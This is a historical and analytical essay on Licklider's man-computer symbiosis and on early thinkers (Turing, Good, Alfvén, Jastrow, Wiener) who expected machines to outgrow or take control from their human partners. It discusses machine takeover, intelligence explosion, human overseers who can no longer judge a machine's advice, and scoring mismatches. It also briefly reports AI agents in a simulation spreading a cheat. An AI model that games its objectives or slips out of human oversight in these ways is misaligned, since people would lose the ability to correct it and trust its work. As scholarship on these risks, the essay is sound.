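# Man-computer symbiosis as a passing stage: early expectations that machines would outgrow their partners, and what they mean for relational alignment

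## Licklider's 1960 essay and its warning that the partnership might not last

Man-computer symbiosis is a close working partnership in which people set the goals and judge the results, while computers do the work between decisions. The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed it in his 1960 essay *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, where he also warned that the partnership was probably temporary, because machines might eventually outdo people at most kinds of thinking.

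The warning bears on a current debate about alignment, the effort to make an AI system's aims and conduct fit what people want or what is good for them. Some researchers hold that alignment is a property of a continuing relationship between humans and AI, not of the AI alone. This view, called relational alignment, assumes that the relationship will continue. Licklider worked to bring such a relationship about, but he expected that the important thinking would eventually happen outside it. Several of his contemporaries also expected machines to surpass people, but they disagreed about what should follow. They came from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener named in 1948.

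### Computing around 1960

Licklider (1915–1990) took degrees in physics, mathematics and psychology and became known for his research on hearing. He knew cybernetics firsthand. According to the memoir *Joseph Carl Robnett Licklider*, his theories of perception drew on Wiener's correlation functions, which measure how closely a signal matches another signal or a delayed copy of itself. Licklider noticed that the nervous system could roughly carry out the steps involved (delaying, multiplying and averaging) as the sound came in. He also spoke at one of the Macy conferences, the postwar meetings where cybernetics took shape, according to the historian Chigusa Ishikawa Kita's *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO* (2003). In 1962 he became the first director of the IPTO, or Information Processing Techniques Office, the Pentagon's fund for computer research.

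To use a computer in those days, a person ordinarily punched holes in cards or tape, gave them to someone who fed the machine, and came back hours or days later. Robert Taylor, a later director of the same office, describes this in his preface to Digital Systems Research Center's *In Memoriam* (1990), a memorial reprint of two of Licklider's essays. This way of working is usually called batch processing. Licklider made fun of it by imagining a commander who tries to direct a battle with a computer's help. The commander formulates the problem today and spends tomorrow with a programmer. The battle is over by the next week, when the machine takes five minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to calculate, then prints twenty feet of numbers that only suggest a tactic for further study.

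One large system, the American air defence network SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment), already worked differently when it went into operation in 1958. Its computers combined reports from many sources into a single picture of the airspace, and its operators sat at consoles with screens. Licklider knew the project well from his years as a consultant to the MIT Lincoln Laboratory. The designer Wesley Clark showed him an experimental computer there that a person could use directly, through a display.

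Licklider took SAGE as a model in a 1957 manuscript, "The Truly SAGE System", which sketched a network of centres where scientists and engineers would share large computers and think with their help. But in a 1958 report to the Air Force, apparently the first document in which he used the phrase "man-computer symbiosis", he complained about the role that SAGE gave its operators. Its designers had meant it to be largely automatic and had brought people in for the tasks that the computer turned out to be unable to do. Kita quotes him as calling the result "too much a matter of men aiding the machine".

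### The proposal

Licklider's 1960 essay begins with the fig tree, which only one insect pollinates. The insect's larva lives and feeds in the tree's ovary, so the two species depend on each other for reproduction and food. Licklider quotes a dictionary definition of symbiosis, the "living together in intimate association" of two dissimilar organisms, and hopes that brains and computers will be coupled just as tightly.

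The comparison implies more dependence than Licklider goes on to argue for. He argues only that people would think much more effectively with computers, not that they cannot think without them. The fig tree and the insect also have fixed roles, whereas Licklider says within a page that the computer may well learn to do what the person does.

Licklider distinguishes symbiosis from an older kind of system that he calls "mechanically extended man", a term he borrows from J. D. North of the British firm Boulton Paul Aircraft. In such a system, the human operator supplies the initiative, the direction and the criterion of success, and the machine only extends an arm or an eye. Licklider observes that there can be no symbiosis because the system contains only one organism.

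Automation fails his test for the opposite reason. Engineers set out to replace people, fall short, and keep a few operators for whatever they could not automate. The people who remain "are there more to help than to be helped". Licklider calls such systems semi-automatic and sees them as unfinished automation, not partnership. This generalizes his complaint about SAGE. He therefore had an idea of what a bad partnership looks like, one in which the person is still present and busy but the machine no longer assists their thinking.

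The computers of 1960 could solve only problems that someone had already fully formulated, with every alternative foreseen. Licklider wanted them to help formulate problems too. A person would try something, the computer would turn up a flaw or an unexpected consequence, and the person would try again. Licklider also wanted this to happen in real time, fast enough that a person could think with a computer as with a colleague whose skills supplement their own.

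Licklider's evidence that machines could help came from a study of himself. In the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to record what he did during the hours he regarded as work, but scaled the plan down when he found that he was mainly keeping records. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He spent hours plotting graphs, or teaching an assistant to plot them, and then saw the relation at a glance. Once he had to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech against background noise, and no two experimenters had defined the ratio of speech to noise in the same way. He spent several hours calculating to make the data comparable and a few seconds learning what he needed. Worse, he found that he had been choosing problems largely by whether the clerical work was manageable.

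Licklider observed only himself, for a few months, and admitted that the sample was inadequate. His observations are good evidence that a machine could save a researcher a lot of time, but they don't support any stronger claim, because they measure how he spent his hours and not what a machine might eventually do. Licklider did the other 15 per cent of the work, the deciding and the insight, himself in 1957 because no machine could yet do it.

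Licklider also argued from the differences between people and computers. People are "noisy, narrow-band devices" with many channels active in parallel, and they can change their own program in light of new information. Computers are very fast and very accurate, but they do only one or a few elementary operations at a time and stick to what someone has programmed. Each can therefore readily do what is difficult or impossible for the other. Later writers call this complementarity, and the whole proposal depends on it. Licklider saw that it might shift, because the capabilities of computers were increasing "almost daily", which he wrote made it hazardous to generalise about them.

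The division of labour follows from these differences. People set the goals and supply the motivation. They ask the questions, form the hypotheses, define the criteria and judge what the computer produces. They vaguely remember relevant earlier work, such as a study from 1947, and roughly where it appeared. They also handle very improbable events and step in when the computer has no routine to apply. Licklider says their contributions will be "approximate and fallible, but leading".

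In Licklider's scheme, the computer turns hypotheses into models and tests them against data. It simulates, calculates, plots, retrieves and does the other clerical work between decisions. It can also make elementary evaluations of a proposed course of action when there is enough basis for formal statistics. In diagnosis and in recognising what is relevant, its role has "a clearly secondary status". Licklider expected human and computer contributions to blend in some operations, so that nobody could say afterwards which had supplied what.

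### The two caveats

Licklider gives his main warning before he describes any of this in detail. Symbiosis, he writes, is "probably not the ultimate paradigm for complex technological systems". He thinks it "entirely possible" that electronic or chemical machines will eventually outdo the brain in most of the functions that people then considered its own. He points to programs that already rivalled human performance in narrow areas. One of them, by Herbert Gelernter, proved theorems in plane geometry at about the pace of Brooklyn high school students and made similar mistakes. He then grants "dominance in the distant future of cerebration" to machines alone, to avoid an argument with enthusiasts for artificial intelligence.

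Licklider makes these claims with different degrees of confidence. He thinks symbiosis is probably not the final stage, and that it is possible machines will outdo the brain in most functions. He concedes that machines alone will dominate thinking, which is not quite the same as predicting it. Quoted alone, the concession makes him sound surer than he was, and "entirely possible" makes him sound less sure.

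Before machines outgrow their human partners, Licklider expects a "fairly long interim" in which people and computers working together make the main intellectual advances. He estimates its length from an Air Force study group's guess that machines would do little militarily significant thinking alone before 1980. That would leave five years to develop symbiosis and 15 to use it. But he adds that the 15 "may be 10 or 500", and that either way those years should be the most creative and exciting in the intellectual history of mankind. The range is too wide to be much of a forecast of dates, though Licklider is confident about the order of events.

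For Licklider, the interim ends when the main advances no longer come from people and computers together. After that, people might go on using computers, talking to them and profiting from them for as long as they liked, but they would no longer be needed for the best thinking.

The other caveat is easy to miss. In the section on the division of labour, Licklider writes that the goals and the motivation will come from people, "of course, at least in the early years". He treats human control of the goals as obvious, but he also puts a time limit on it. He does not say who would set the goals afterwards, how the change would come about, or whether he would welcome it. In the summary at the head of the essay, he gives people the goals with no time limit and leaves out the machines' eventual dominance, so anyone who reads only the summary will take symbiosis for a permanent arrangement.

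Licklider concedes "cerebration", or thinking, to the machines, but he concedes nothing about who has authority over them or whose purposes they serve. He had separated these matters a little earlier, when he remarked that in one sense any man-made system is intended to help people outside it, whatever happens to the operator inside. By that distinction, machines could take over all the thinking within a system, and the system would still exist for somebody else's benefit.

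His discussion of programming languages points the same way. He says that people tell a computer which steps to take, but tell one another what they want done. Few travellers, in his example, leave Boston for Los Angeles with a detailed itinerary. Borrowing from Wiener, he says they keep reducing the amount by which they are "not yet in the smog". He expected that computers would eventually devise their own procedures "for achieving stated goals". Such a machine may be far better than its user at working out the steps, but someone still has to set the goal.

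The essay allows for a future in which machines do the thinking and people still set the goals. Licklider's phrase "at least in the early years" suggests that he was unwilling to promise that future. He also doesn't explain how people would keep control of the goals of a system that reasoned better than they did.

### Forecast or tactical concession

Licklider's main caveat can be read as tactical. He says in the same sentence that he wants to avoid an argument, and he could concede the distant future to his rivals without weakening his case for research money meant for the next ten years. In Licklider's papers, Kita found a 1961 draft report to an Air Force advisory panel, "The Cerebral Frontier", which dealt with three competing programmes: artificial intelligence, man-computer symbiosis and bionics, the imitation of living systems in engineering. Licklider tried to present symbiosis as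 the most practical of them. His 1958 report opens with a spoof in which the President presses a golden button and the computer announces that it is glad he asked that question. Licklider then rejects this picture of the thinking machine. In Kita's view, he used the word "symbiosis" to express his opposition to full automation.

The first evidence that Licklider was sincere is the word "other" in his remark that he wishes to avoid argument with "(other) enthusiasts for artificial intelligence". The natural reading is that he counts himself among the enthusiasts. Kita reads it as meaning enthusiasts other than the researchers whose programs Licklider has just cited. The grammar allows that, but the brackets would then be pointless, and Licklider would oddly be trying to avoid argument with everyone in the field except the people whose work had impressed him.

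Licklider's conduct also fits the natural reading. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, was a student in his seminar and named him as a mentor. In the 1957 manuscript, Licklider saw "little reason to restrict either the man or the machine" to the zone that at first seemed to be its own. He urged work on artificial intelligence because a machine made partly in man's image would be easier to couple with a man. Although the 1961 draft treated symbiosis and artificial intelligence as rivals, it recommended money for both. Four of the first nine organisations he later funded received some of that money for artificial intelligence.

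The smaller caveat is even better evidence that Licklider was sincere. Nobody was asking him to concede anything about goals, yet he qualified the first item on his list of what people will do, the one most readers would have accepted as it stood. He had no need to do that if he was only trying to placate his critics.

On balance, Licklider seems to have sincerely believed that machines might well come to think better than people, and that symbiosis was therefore probably a stage. The wording of his concession looks tactical, since he chose its most generous form, "machines alone", to avoid a quarrel. He did oppose automation, as Kita describes, but he objected to attempting it too early, which left people with only the tasks machines couldn't do. He could still expect automation to succeed in the end.

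Ivan Sutherland, who succeeded Licklider at the IPTO, shared his expectation but was less patient. He argued that if researchers built a machine that could prove new theorems all by itself, the semi-automated laboratory in which a mathematician proves theorems with a computer's help would be "useless". He predicted that interest in systems where a person and a machine work together would give way to interest in computers that sense and act directly on the world, including the people in it. Kita presents this as a disagreement with Licklider about complete automation, but Sutherland also placed the change in "the distant future". The two men disagreed less about where computing was heading than about whether human-machine systems were worth building in the meantime.

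### What became of the caveat

There is little evidence on whether Licklider kept this view. His book *Libraries of the Future* (1965) expands the thinking centres of 1957 into a "procognitive system", a network of time-shared computers with people at the consoles. That design is for the period when people and computers work together, and it doesn't imply any view about what comes after.

In 1968 Licklider and Taylor published "The Computer as a Communication Device". They do not mention machines outgrowing people. They expect future programs to be "supplementary to one's own capabilities, rather than competitive", and they say that a computer alone can make no contribution that will help. They also describe an assistant program called OLIVER, named after the computer scientist Oliver Selfridge, which would take notes, handle minor business for its owner and know the owner's "value structure".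 The owner would still set the purposes, and the program would learn them in order to serve them.

This is weak evidence that Licklider had changed his long-term forecast. He and Taylor were writing about communication between people, over networks that they thought might be working in six years. Licklider had put the dominance of machines in the distant future, so he had no reason to bring it up. The article is good evidence of what he wanted from computers in the near term.

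Readers have mostly taken from the 1960 essay what was useful to them. In a 1961 lecture at MIT, John McCarthy, another founder of artificial intelligence, introduced it as a recent paper on time-sharing, the technique by which one computer serves many users at once, though Licklider had given that subject two paragraphs. In 1990 Taylor praised the essay as "a guide for decades of computer research to follow" but did not mention Licklider's doubt that the partnership would last.

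The historian Thierry Bardini discusses the forecast in *Bootstrapping* (2000) but goes further than Licklider did. According to Bardini, Licklider envisaged machine thought surpassing human direction and becoming independent of it, as a stage in human evolution. The essay supports the first claim if "surpassing" means surpassing human thought. Its only support for independence from human direction is the phrase "at least in the early years", which leaves the question open.

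## The view that partnership is a stage before machines think alone: Turing, Good, Alfvén and Jastrow

Licklider's essay is mostly about the partnership itself, with only a few sentences about its end. The mathematician Alan Turing, the statistician I. J. Good, the physicist Hannes Alfvén and the astronomer Robert Jastrow wrote more about the end. All four expected machines to outgrow human help, but for different reasons, some much better than others.

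The idea is older than computers. The English writer Samuel Butler, then living in New Zealand, set it out in 1863 in "Darwin Among the Machines", a newspaper letter reprinted on the blog Rough Type. Butler treats machines as a new kingdom of life. He argues that people, by breeding machines for usefulness, are creating their own successors and will one day be to the machines "what the horse and the dog are to man". He expects the machines to be kind masters, because they will need people to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce.

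But Butler thinks the machines will need people only until they can reproduce by themselves, and that people may well give them that ability, since "man's interest lies in that direction". He ends by calling for the destruction of every machine. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), he imagined a country that had destroyed its machines for this reason.

Butler was writing satire and knew nothing about computers, but he saw that any partnership based on mutual need is vulnerable, because people keep working to make themselves less necessary.

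### From teacher to pupil

Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, describes a machine that learns. It would start out fairly simple, with a memory of everything it had said and heard, and indexes for looking up what it had done in similar situations and how that had turned out. A schoolmaster who knew nothing of how it worked would teach it, using two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. Late in its education, the machine would investigate its own rules for making choices.

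Turing then considers what would follow if such machines were possible. Intellectuals would fear losing their jobs, but he thinks they would probably be mistaken, because they would have "plenty to do" in trying to understand what the machines were trying to say and in keeping their own intelligence "up to the standard set by the machines". (A 1996 printing of the talk leaves out the words about understanding.) Turing says that once machine thinking had started, it would probably not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers".

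People therefore become the pupils. At the start of the talk a person teaches a machine, and by the end people are trying to reach a standard set by machines. Licklider wanted people to judge the computer's work, but pupils can hardly judge a lesson they don't yet understand. Trying to keep up would keep Turing's intellectuals busy and perhaps make them wiser, but he doesn't suggest that the machines would gain anything from having pupils. The machines would not die, and they could "converse with each other to sharpen their wits".

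Turing concludes that at some stage people should expect the machines to take control, as in *Erewhon*. This doesn't follow from what he has said, because a machine may think better than its owners without ruling them. Turing allowed for that in another broadcast of the same year, when he said that people might keep the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments" and would still feel "greatly humbled".

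Turing enjoyed provoking intellectuals, and some of his readers have taken the ending as a joke. But he had been making similar remarks for years, and he gave a better argument in a 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society than in the 1951 talk. In the lecture, he divided the people who would work with a planned computer into "masters", who would devise its instructions, and "servants", who would feed it cards. He said the machine would in time take over the work of both. The masters would lose theirs because once a technique becomes routine, someone can write instructions for the machine to carry it out.

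That argument applies to Licklider's division between routine work and judgement, because work that takes judgement today may be routine in ten years. The boundary can move only towards the computer. Turing did not show that the computer must eventually take over all the work, because some of it might never become routine.

### Machines that design machines

Turing did not explain in 1951 why machines would pull ahead so quickly, beyond saying that they would live on and talk to one another. Good, who had worked with him as a codebreaker during the war, offered an explanation. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, is mostly concerned with nerve cells and early artificial neural networks. Near the end he remarks that a good enough machine could be "put to work designing an even better machine", and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. He described the earlier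 steps in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) and gave the argument its best-known form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. People build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Good regards this as the main problem.
2. At many times the expense, they build one with the latent intelligence of a human baby. For a small percentage more, they get a baby Newton.
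3. They educate the machine, teach it how it is built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.
4. The new machine designs a better one still, and so on. In 1965 Good calls this an "intelligence explosion".
5. Science advances far faster than any science ever has. The machines tackle its hardest problems, and human scientists "might have to take a back seat".

Good starts with the lizard because evolution took billions of years to produce a baby, and only about a million of those years involved human forms. But the time natural selection took may be a poor guide to what engineers will find hard, and Good himself called evolution "extremely wasteful and blind". In 1962 computers could already play draughts, which a lizard can't, but they could do very little of what a lizard does. The later steps of Good's argument would be unaffected if engineers reached a capable designer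 by some other route.

The claim that a Newton costs little more than a baby assumes that intelligence can be scaled up easily. In a note, Good considers the objection that a brain with too many neurons might be impossible to organise, just as some businesses and countries are too large to run well. This would explain why genius seems close to madness. He prefers other explanations of why people are not cleverer. A larger head might make the body top-heavy, and smaller neurons might be too noisy. A machine would escape those limits. Good also reports R. A. Fairthorne's warning that experiments with small artificial networks may be misleading about large ones. Large networks could therefore turn out better or worse than the small ones suggest.

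The argument depends most on the claim that skilled designers will keep producing better designers. Good's 1965 version makes this seem almost true by definition. He defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.

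Good's argument has a gap. "Any man" is one person, but the first ultraintelligent machine would presumably be the work of many people, drawing on years of earlier research. The machine could outdo each of them individually without outdoing all of them together. If Good means that it outdoes the whole group, then it can improve on the group's best design, which is the machine itself, but this guarantees only one better machine.

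Good's intelligence explosion requires a long series of machines, each better than the last at designing machines, and the gains must not shrink too fast. Suppose the first redesign adds 10 units of design skill and each later redesign adds half as much as the one before. The gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and their total never exceeds 20. If each gain is at least as large as the one before, the total has no limit. Good gives no strong reason to expect one pattern over the other. A better designer finds the next improvement more easily, but earlier designers will already have made the easiest improvements. Only experience with actual machines can show which effect is stronger.

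The speed of the process is uncertain too. Good thought that electronic components would run about a million times as fast as neurons. If all of that speed went into faster thinking, a machine could do a year's worth of human thinking in about half a minute, but it would still have to wait for someone to test and build its designs.

Good acknowledged in 1962 that he might be wrong. Machines might have a ceiling, and might prove "merely fantastically useful" for work that needs a little intelligence and an immense memory. In that case he would put his hopes in specially bred men and women. But he thought it "odds on" that there was no ceiling. He also saw that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. Improvement would then continue, but the machine would get what it wanted and remain selfish.

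Good's conclusion about people doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. If machines improved slowly and levelled off well above the best human scientists, the scientists could still end up in a secondary role. An explosion mainly affects how much warning they get. In 1959 Good thought that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near a "critical size", so the transition between having no very good machine and having "a great many exceedingly good ones" would be very short. He urged more work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt, whereas Licklider looked forward to the interim for its discoveries.

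Even then, it isn't certain that scientists must take a back seat. An associate editor of the 1962 volume suggested in a note to Good's chapter that people might keep an advantage in some very hard fields because they have experiences that nobody can translate into machine language. The editor's example, psychical research, is a weak one, but the suggestion doesn't depend on it. Good hoped that there would eventually be only one of these machines, under United Nations control, because several might come into conflict. A single machine, however brilliant, might not have time for every problem, and people could then still do useful work on the ones it had not reached.

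In his 1965 paper, Good gives machines the advantage in speed and accuracy for routine calculation, and people the advantage in imagination. Licklider had based symbiosis on much the same contrast. For Good, this difference can only be temporary, because an ultraintelligent machine by definition surpasses people in every intellectual activity, including imagination. In 1959 he had used the word "symbiosis" for a partnership between two parts of a machine. He guessed that an efficient intelligent machine would combine a general-purpose computer, for the parts of thinking that people had fully analysed, with a partly random network for the rest.

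In 1959 Good wrote that the explosion might lead to a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it, and that the important thing would be to give them "the aim of serving human beings". In 1965 he wrote that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. It would be the last invention people need ever make, but only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Connolly, Althaus and Skipper quote this passage in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*. People may still decide what the machines are for at this stage, but they depend on the machines to tell them how to stay in control.

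### Machines that look after themselves

Even Good's ultraintelligent machine might need people to keep it running. Butler had seen that a partnership could depend on upkeep as well as thought, and Alfvén built a novel around the moment when machines no longer need human upkeep. He published *The Tale of the Big Computer* (1966) under the name Olof Johannesson, four years before he won the Nobel Prize in Physics. According to Triple Canopy's *The Tale of the Big Computer*, a 2011 essay on the novel, Alfvén began it as a story for his five-year-old grandson, but his daughter told him the subject suited adults better.

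The novel is written as a history from the far future. Its narrator calls the time since the first computer the "symbiotic age", a period of "fruitful cooperation" between people and computers that is now nearly over. The narrator remarks that "the adaptation was reciprocal". Computers take over more and more routine intellectual work, while people spend more of their time improving and maintaining the computers and follow their advice in one field after another.

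Then the power fails everywhere at once. Nobody knows how to supply food or water without the computers, and most people die. The survivors use archives and museums to rebuild civilisation, including the computers. Because human power struggles and mistakes had caused the disaster, the survivors decide to keep people out of society's vital functions. Computers learn to maintain themselves and to reproduce, though breeding a new one takes many hundreds of "parents" assembled into a supercomputer.

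By the narrator's time a supercomputer can also outthink a human brain, although a single ordinary computer still can't. But the narrator attaches "special importance" to the fact that computers no longer depend on people, which ends the symbiosis. People now live "like parasites" on the machines, in great comfort, with just enough work to keep them from having too much leisure.

Licklider's interim ends differently, when people and computers together no longer make the main intellectual advances. Either ending could come first, because a machine could think better than anyone while still depending on people for electricity, or run its own power stations while still needing human ideas.

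In the last chapter the supercomputers are working out whether to keep the human race. The narrator is confident that they will keep some people out of respect for tradition, as people kept a few horses after the invention of the engine. People may also be useful as insurance, because after the disaster the computers lay helpless and only people could start again from nature. The arguments against keeping them are the risk of human interference, which the narrator thinks is small, and the expense. The narrator asks whether society "can afford mankind". Only their use as insurance gives people something to contribute, and its value falls as the machines become more secure.

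The novel offers a believable account of how this could happen, though it can't show that any of it will. The narrator's good cheer should not be mistaken for Alfvén's. Triple Canopy takes the narrator to be a computer, while The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Johannesson, Olof* allows that it may be human. In a 2024 request for money for a new edition, posted on the funding site Manifund, a historian at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm points out that Alfvén's machines take over because they are efficient and convenient, without any hostility, and calls the story a "creeping" version of Good's intelligence explosion. The story hardly needs even a creeping explosion, because its people make themselves dispensable through a series of sensible decisions, the most important of which is a safety measure.

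In his 1978 essay for Time, *Toward an Intelligence Beyond Man's*, Jastrow is at first hopeful about the partnership. He expects "ultra-intelligent" machines to work with "our best minds" on all the serious problems of the day, combining brute reasoning power with human intuition. He then reports the view of John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, that people and computers will form a lasting union in which each depends completely on the other. Jastrow disagrees in the next sentence, writing that the partnership "will not last very long."

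His reasons are that computers are improving with no natural limit in sight, and that the human brain has not changed much in size for 100,000 years because a skull can hold only so much. He expects a new species, probably made of silicon, to arise out of humanity and surpass it. He writes that only a "carbon-chemistry chauvinist" would assume that it must be flesh and blood.

Jastrow accepts Kemeny's description of the partnership but not that it will last. Kemeny expected it to last because computers would need people to supply electricity and spare parts and to build new computers. Jastrow's objection is about intelligence, but a computer much cleverer than any person would still need electricity, so he doesn't address Kemeny's reason. Alfvén's self-repairing computers would supply the missing answer.

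The fixed size of the brain also doesn't prove that the partnership will be short, as Jastrow warns it will be. The pair can improve through the computer even if the person does not. The human share of the work may shrink, but it disappears only if machines acquire the intuition that Jastrow assigns to people. His warning is also hard to reconcile with his estimate, based on the history of life, that the new species will probably take about a million years to evolve. He may mean that computers will overtake people long before anyone would call them a species, but he doesn't say so.

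### Where they part from Licklider

All four writers treat human ability as more or less fixed while machines improve. Good hoped to breed geniuses, but only if machines reached a limit. Alfvén's narrator dismisses attempts to improve the brain with surgery and drugs because nerve impulses are too slow.

Their case is strongest when their arguments are combined. Turing explains how routine work passes from people to machines, Good adds that machines may come to design machines, and Alfvén describes machines that no longer need people to maintain them. The combined argument works without a runaway explosion, but it requires that people have no lasting advantage in any kind of thinking that matters, and none of the four proves that. They are more convincing when they explain that people would keep handing over work because each step is useful to the person who takes it.

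Their agreement is also weaker evidence than four independent opinions would be, because Turing had read Butler, Good had worked with Turing, and Jastrow's "ultra-intelligent" machines recall Good's term.

Licklider shared their view of where computing was probably heading, but he was more cautious about it than Jastrow and more interested in what people and computers could do first. His larger disagreement with them was over control. Licklider conceded only that machines might dominate thinking. Turing expected them to take control as well, Alfvén's computers already have it, and Jastrow's new species replaces humanity at the head of evolution. Good was closest to Licklider. He also imagined machines that did the thinking while people still had a say in its purpose, but he warned that someone would have to give the machines that purpose, and that people could not assume the machines would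 obey.

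## Two responses to being surpassed: Wiener's warning and McCulloch's acceptance

Norbert Wiener and the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch, who chaired the Macy conferences, both expected machines to surpass people in at least some kinds of thinking. Wiener thought this would make machines dangerous to work with. McCulloch was untroubled, because he expected any machines that outlived humanity to carry on what people had begun.

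Wiener gave his warning in a lecture in Chicago in December 1959, and *Science* printed a version the following May, soon after Licklider's essay appeared. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) opens with the popular belief that a machine can only put out what someone has put into it. People often inferred from this that a machine must always remain subject to its makers, and dismissed Butler's prediction that machines might take control. Wiener rejected both the belief and the inference. He held that machines can go beyond "some of the limitations of their designers", which may make them both effective and dangerous.

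### The program that beat its author

Wiener's main evidence was a checkers (draughts) program by Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM. No computer could follow every line of play to the end of the game, so the program scored the positions it could reach, roughly like this:

score = (weight 1 × advantage in pieces) + (weight 2 × freedom to move) + (weight 3 × squares commanded) + ...

It then chose the move with the best score. A program whose weights never change plays rigidly, and an opponent who finds a trick can keep using it. Samuel's program adjusted its own weights based on experience.

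Samuel reported in 1959 that his checkers program could learn to play better than he could in 8 or 10 hours of machine time. He had given it the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features that might matter, without specifying how much each feature counted or whether it was good or bad.

Wiener concluded that such machines escape "from the completely effective control of the man who has made them". Samuel had lost less control than this suggests, because he could still switch the computer off or rewrite the program. But he could no longer predict the program's moves or reliably suggest better ones.

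The program was also weaker than its reputation suggested. Wiener noted that learning programs played the endgame clumsily because they used the same strategy throughout the game. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* describes the program as a monumental achievement that never lived up to its billing. Still, it gave Wiener the one case he needed of a machine's judgement overtaking its maker's.

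This matters for Licklider's partnership because the person in it judges what the computer produces. Samuel could no longer judge a move by asking whether he would have played it, but he could still judge the result, because the rules of checkers determine who has won.

Few human aims come with such rules. Wiener imagined a learning machine that decides when to press the button in a nuclear war. Nobody could train it on real wars, so its makers would have to use war games. If the scoring of those games differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win "a nominal victory on points" while sacrificing national survival. Once people can't judge the machine's individual moves, a good outcome depends on whether they chose the right scoring.

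### Criticism that comes too late

Wiener allowed that people might eventually be able to understand any machine, but he worried that they might understand it too late. A machine that is no cleverer than its critics can still get ahead of them by working faster.

He compared the problem to locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which patients may have sound muscles but cannot stand because they cannot sense where their limbs are. Someone who can switch a machine off but lacks timely information is in much the same position. In another of his examples, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output bankrupts its owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

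Licklider saw the same difference in speed as an advantage, because the computer could do hours of clerical work between two human decisions. But the more a machine does in that time, the later the person may be to notice a problem. Frontier's *AI Is Starting to Build Its Successor. Who Gets to Say Wait?* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which AI agents at a simulated mathematics conference had already spread a cheat and complained about it by the time any human read the complaints.

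Wiener's argument is strongest for actions, such as a missile launch, that are in his words "so fast and irrevocable" that nobody can intervene. A scientist can throw away a misleading graph, so partnership in research is fairly safe from this danger as long as someone checks the results before anyone acts on them. Wiener wanted human understanding to keep pace with the machine's performance. People could also make the machine wait for them, but they would lose some of the speed that made it useful.

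### The clever slave

Wiener also compared intelligent machines to slaves. He granted that slavery is cruel, but argued that it is also self-contradictory. A master wants a slave who is obedient but intelligent enough to help him, and "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". Wiener was sure that many clever Greek philosophers had dominated the less intelligent Romans who owned them.

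This is only an example, and how well it applies to machines depends on why the master loses control. A slave may use his intelligence to outwit his master because he has wishes of his own, which a machine need not have.

But a master can lose control even to a loyal slave. If he can't follow the slave's reasoning, he has to take the advice or ignore it, and ignoring good advice hurts him. Before long he is approving whatever the slave proposes. The same could happen with a machine that wants nothing. The person in Licklider's partnership would still officially set the goals, but the machine would determine which options the person considered.

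Good's hope for an ultraintelligent machine docile enough to explain how to control it faces this problem, because the master would be asking the slave how to keep him a slave. Wiener showed that obedience becomes harder to verify as the gap in intelligence grows, but not that Good's hope is impossible. His word "complete" leaves room for an assistant that is brilliant in one field and easy to check, or for a master clever enough to notice bad advice.

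### The level that keeps moving up

Wiener was more encouraging about what people could still contribute. He saw thinking as a series of levels. In chess, a player chooses moves at one level and a strategy at the next. At the level above that, the player weighs the considerations behind the strategy and decides how much of the record of past games is still a useful guide. Each level requires studying more of the past than the one below.

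A program with fixed weights works at the lowest level. Samuel's program worked at the next level because it improved its own policy. Wiener saw no definite limit to the level machines could reach, but he thought the brain was far better at the higher levels because it can reorganise itself. "For a long time at least", he wrote, there would always be some level at which the brain was better, though that level "may shift upwards and upwards".

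If he was right, humans and machines can remain complementary even as machines improve a great deal, but the human's role has to keep changing. A person who once chose the moves later chooses how the machine should weigh them, and later still judges whether its way of learning has become outdated.

Each promotion to more important decisions also takes people further from the work. Wiener warned that automatic programming leaves designers without an effective understanding of many of the steps by which a machine reaches its conclusions. People might therefore keep the most important decisions but lose the detailed knowledge they need to make them well. He also promised the arrangement only for "a long time", which is about as vague as Licklider's "fairly long interim".

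Wiener's general description of the danger fits Licklider's symbiosis closely. He expected disaster wherever "two agencies essentially foreign to each other" work towards a common purpose without fully communicating it. He recalled W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Wiener wrote that people who start a machine they can't stop in time had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really desire and not "a colorful imitation of it". He didn't reject the partnership, but he made it depend on people being able to say what they want, which Licklider had treated as the human partner's strength.

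### Samuel's reply

Samuel answered Wiener in Science on 16 September 1960, and Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the central passages. Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie", that it has no will and that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Wiener had set out to refute this belief, and his best example was Samuel's own program. According to Samuel, any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by the programmer's rules. He argued that anyone who disagreed had to believe either in magic or that people are as mechanical as machines.

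Samuel was right about the aim, since he had chosen winning as the program's goal and the program had not. But the program arrived at its weights through play, and he had not known what they would be. He could say that he had put them in indirectly by writing the learning procedure, but then a programmer can put things into a machine without knowing what they are, which is all that Wiener's warning requires.

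Wiener feared a machine that contained nothing but its programmer's intentions, badly expressed. Such a machine could do harm without having a will, like the magic in his stories, which does harm by granting wishes literally.

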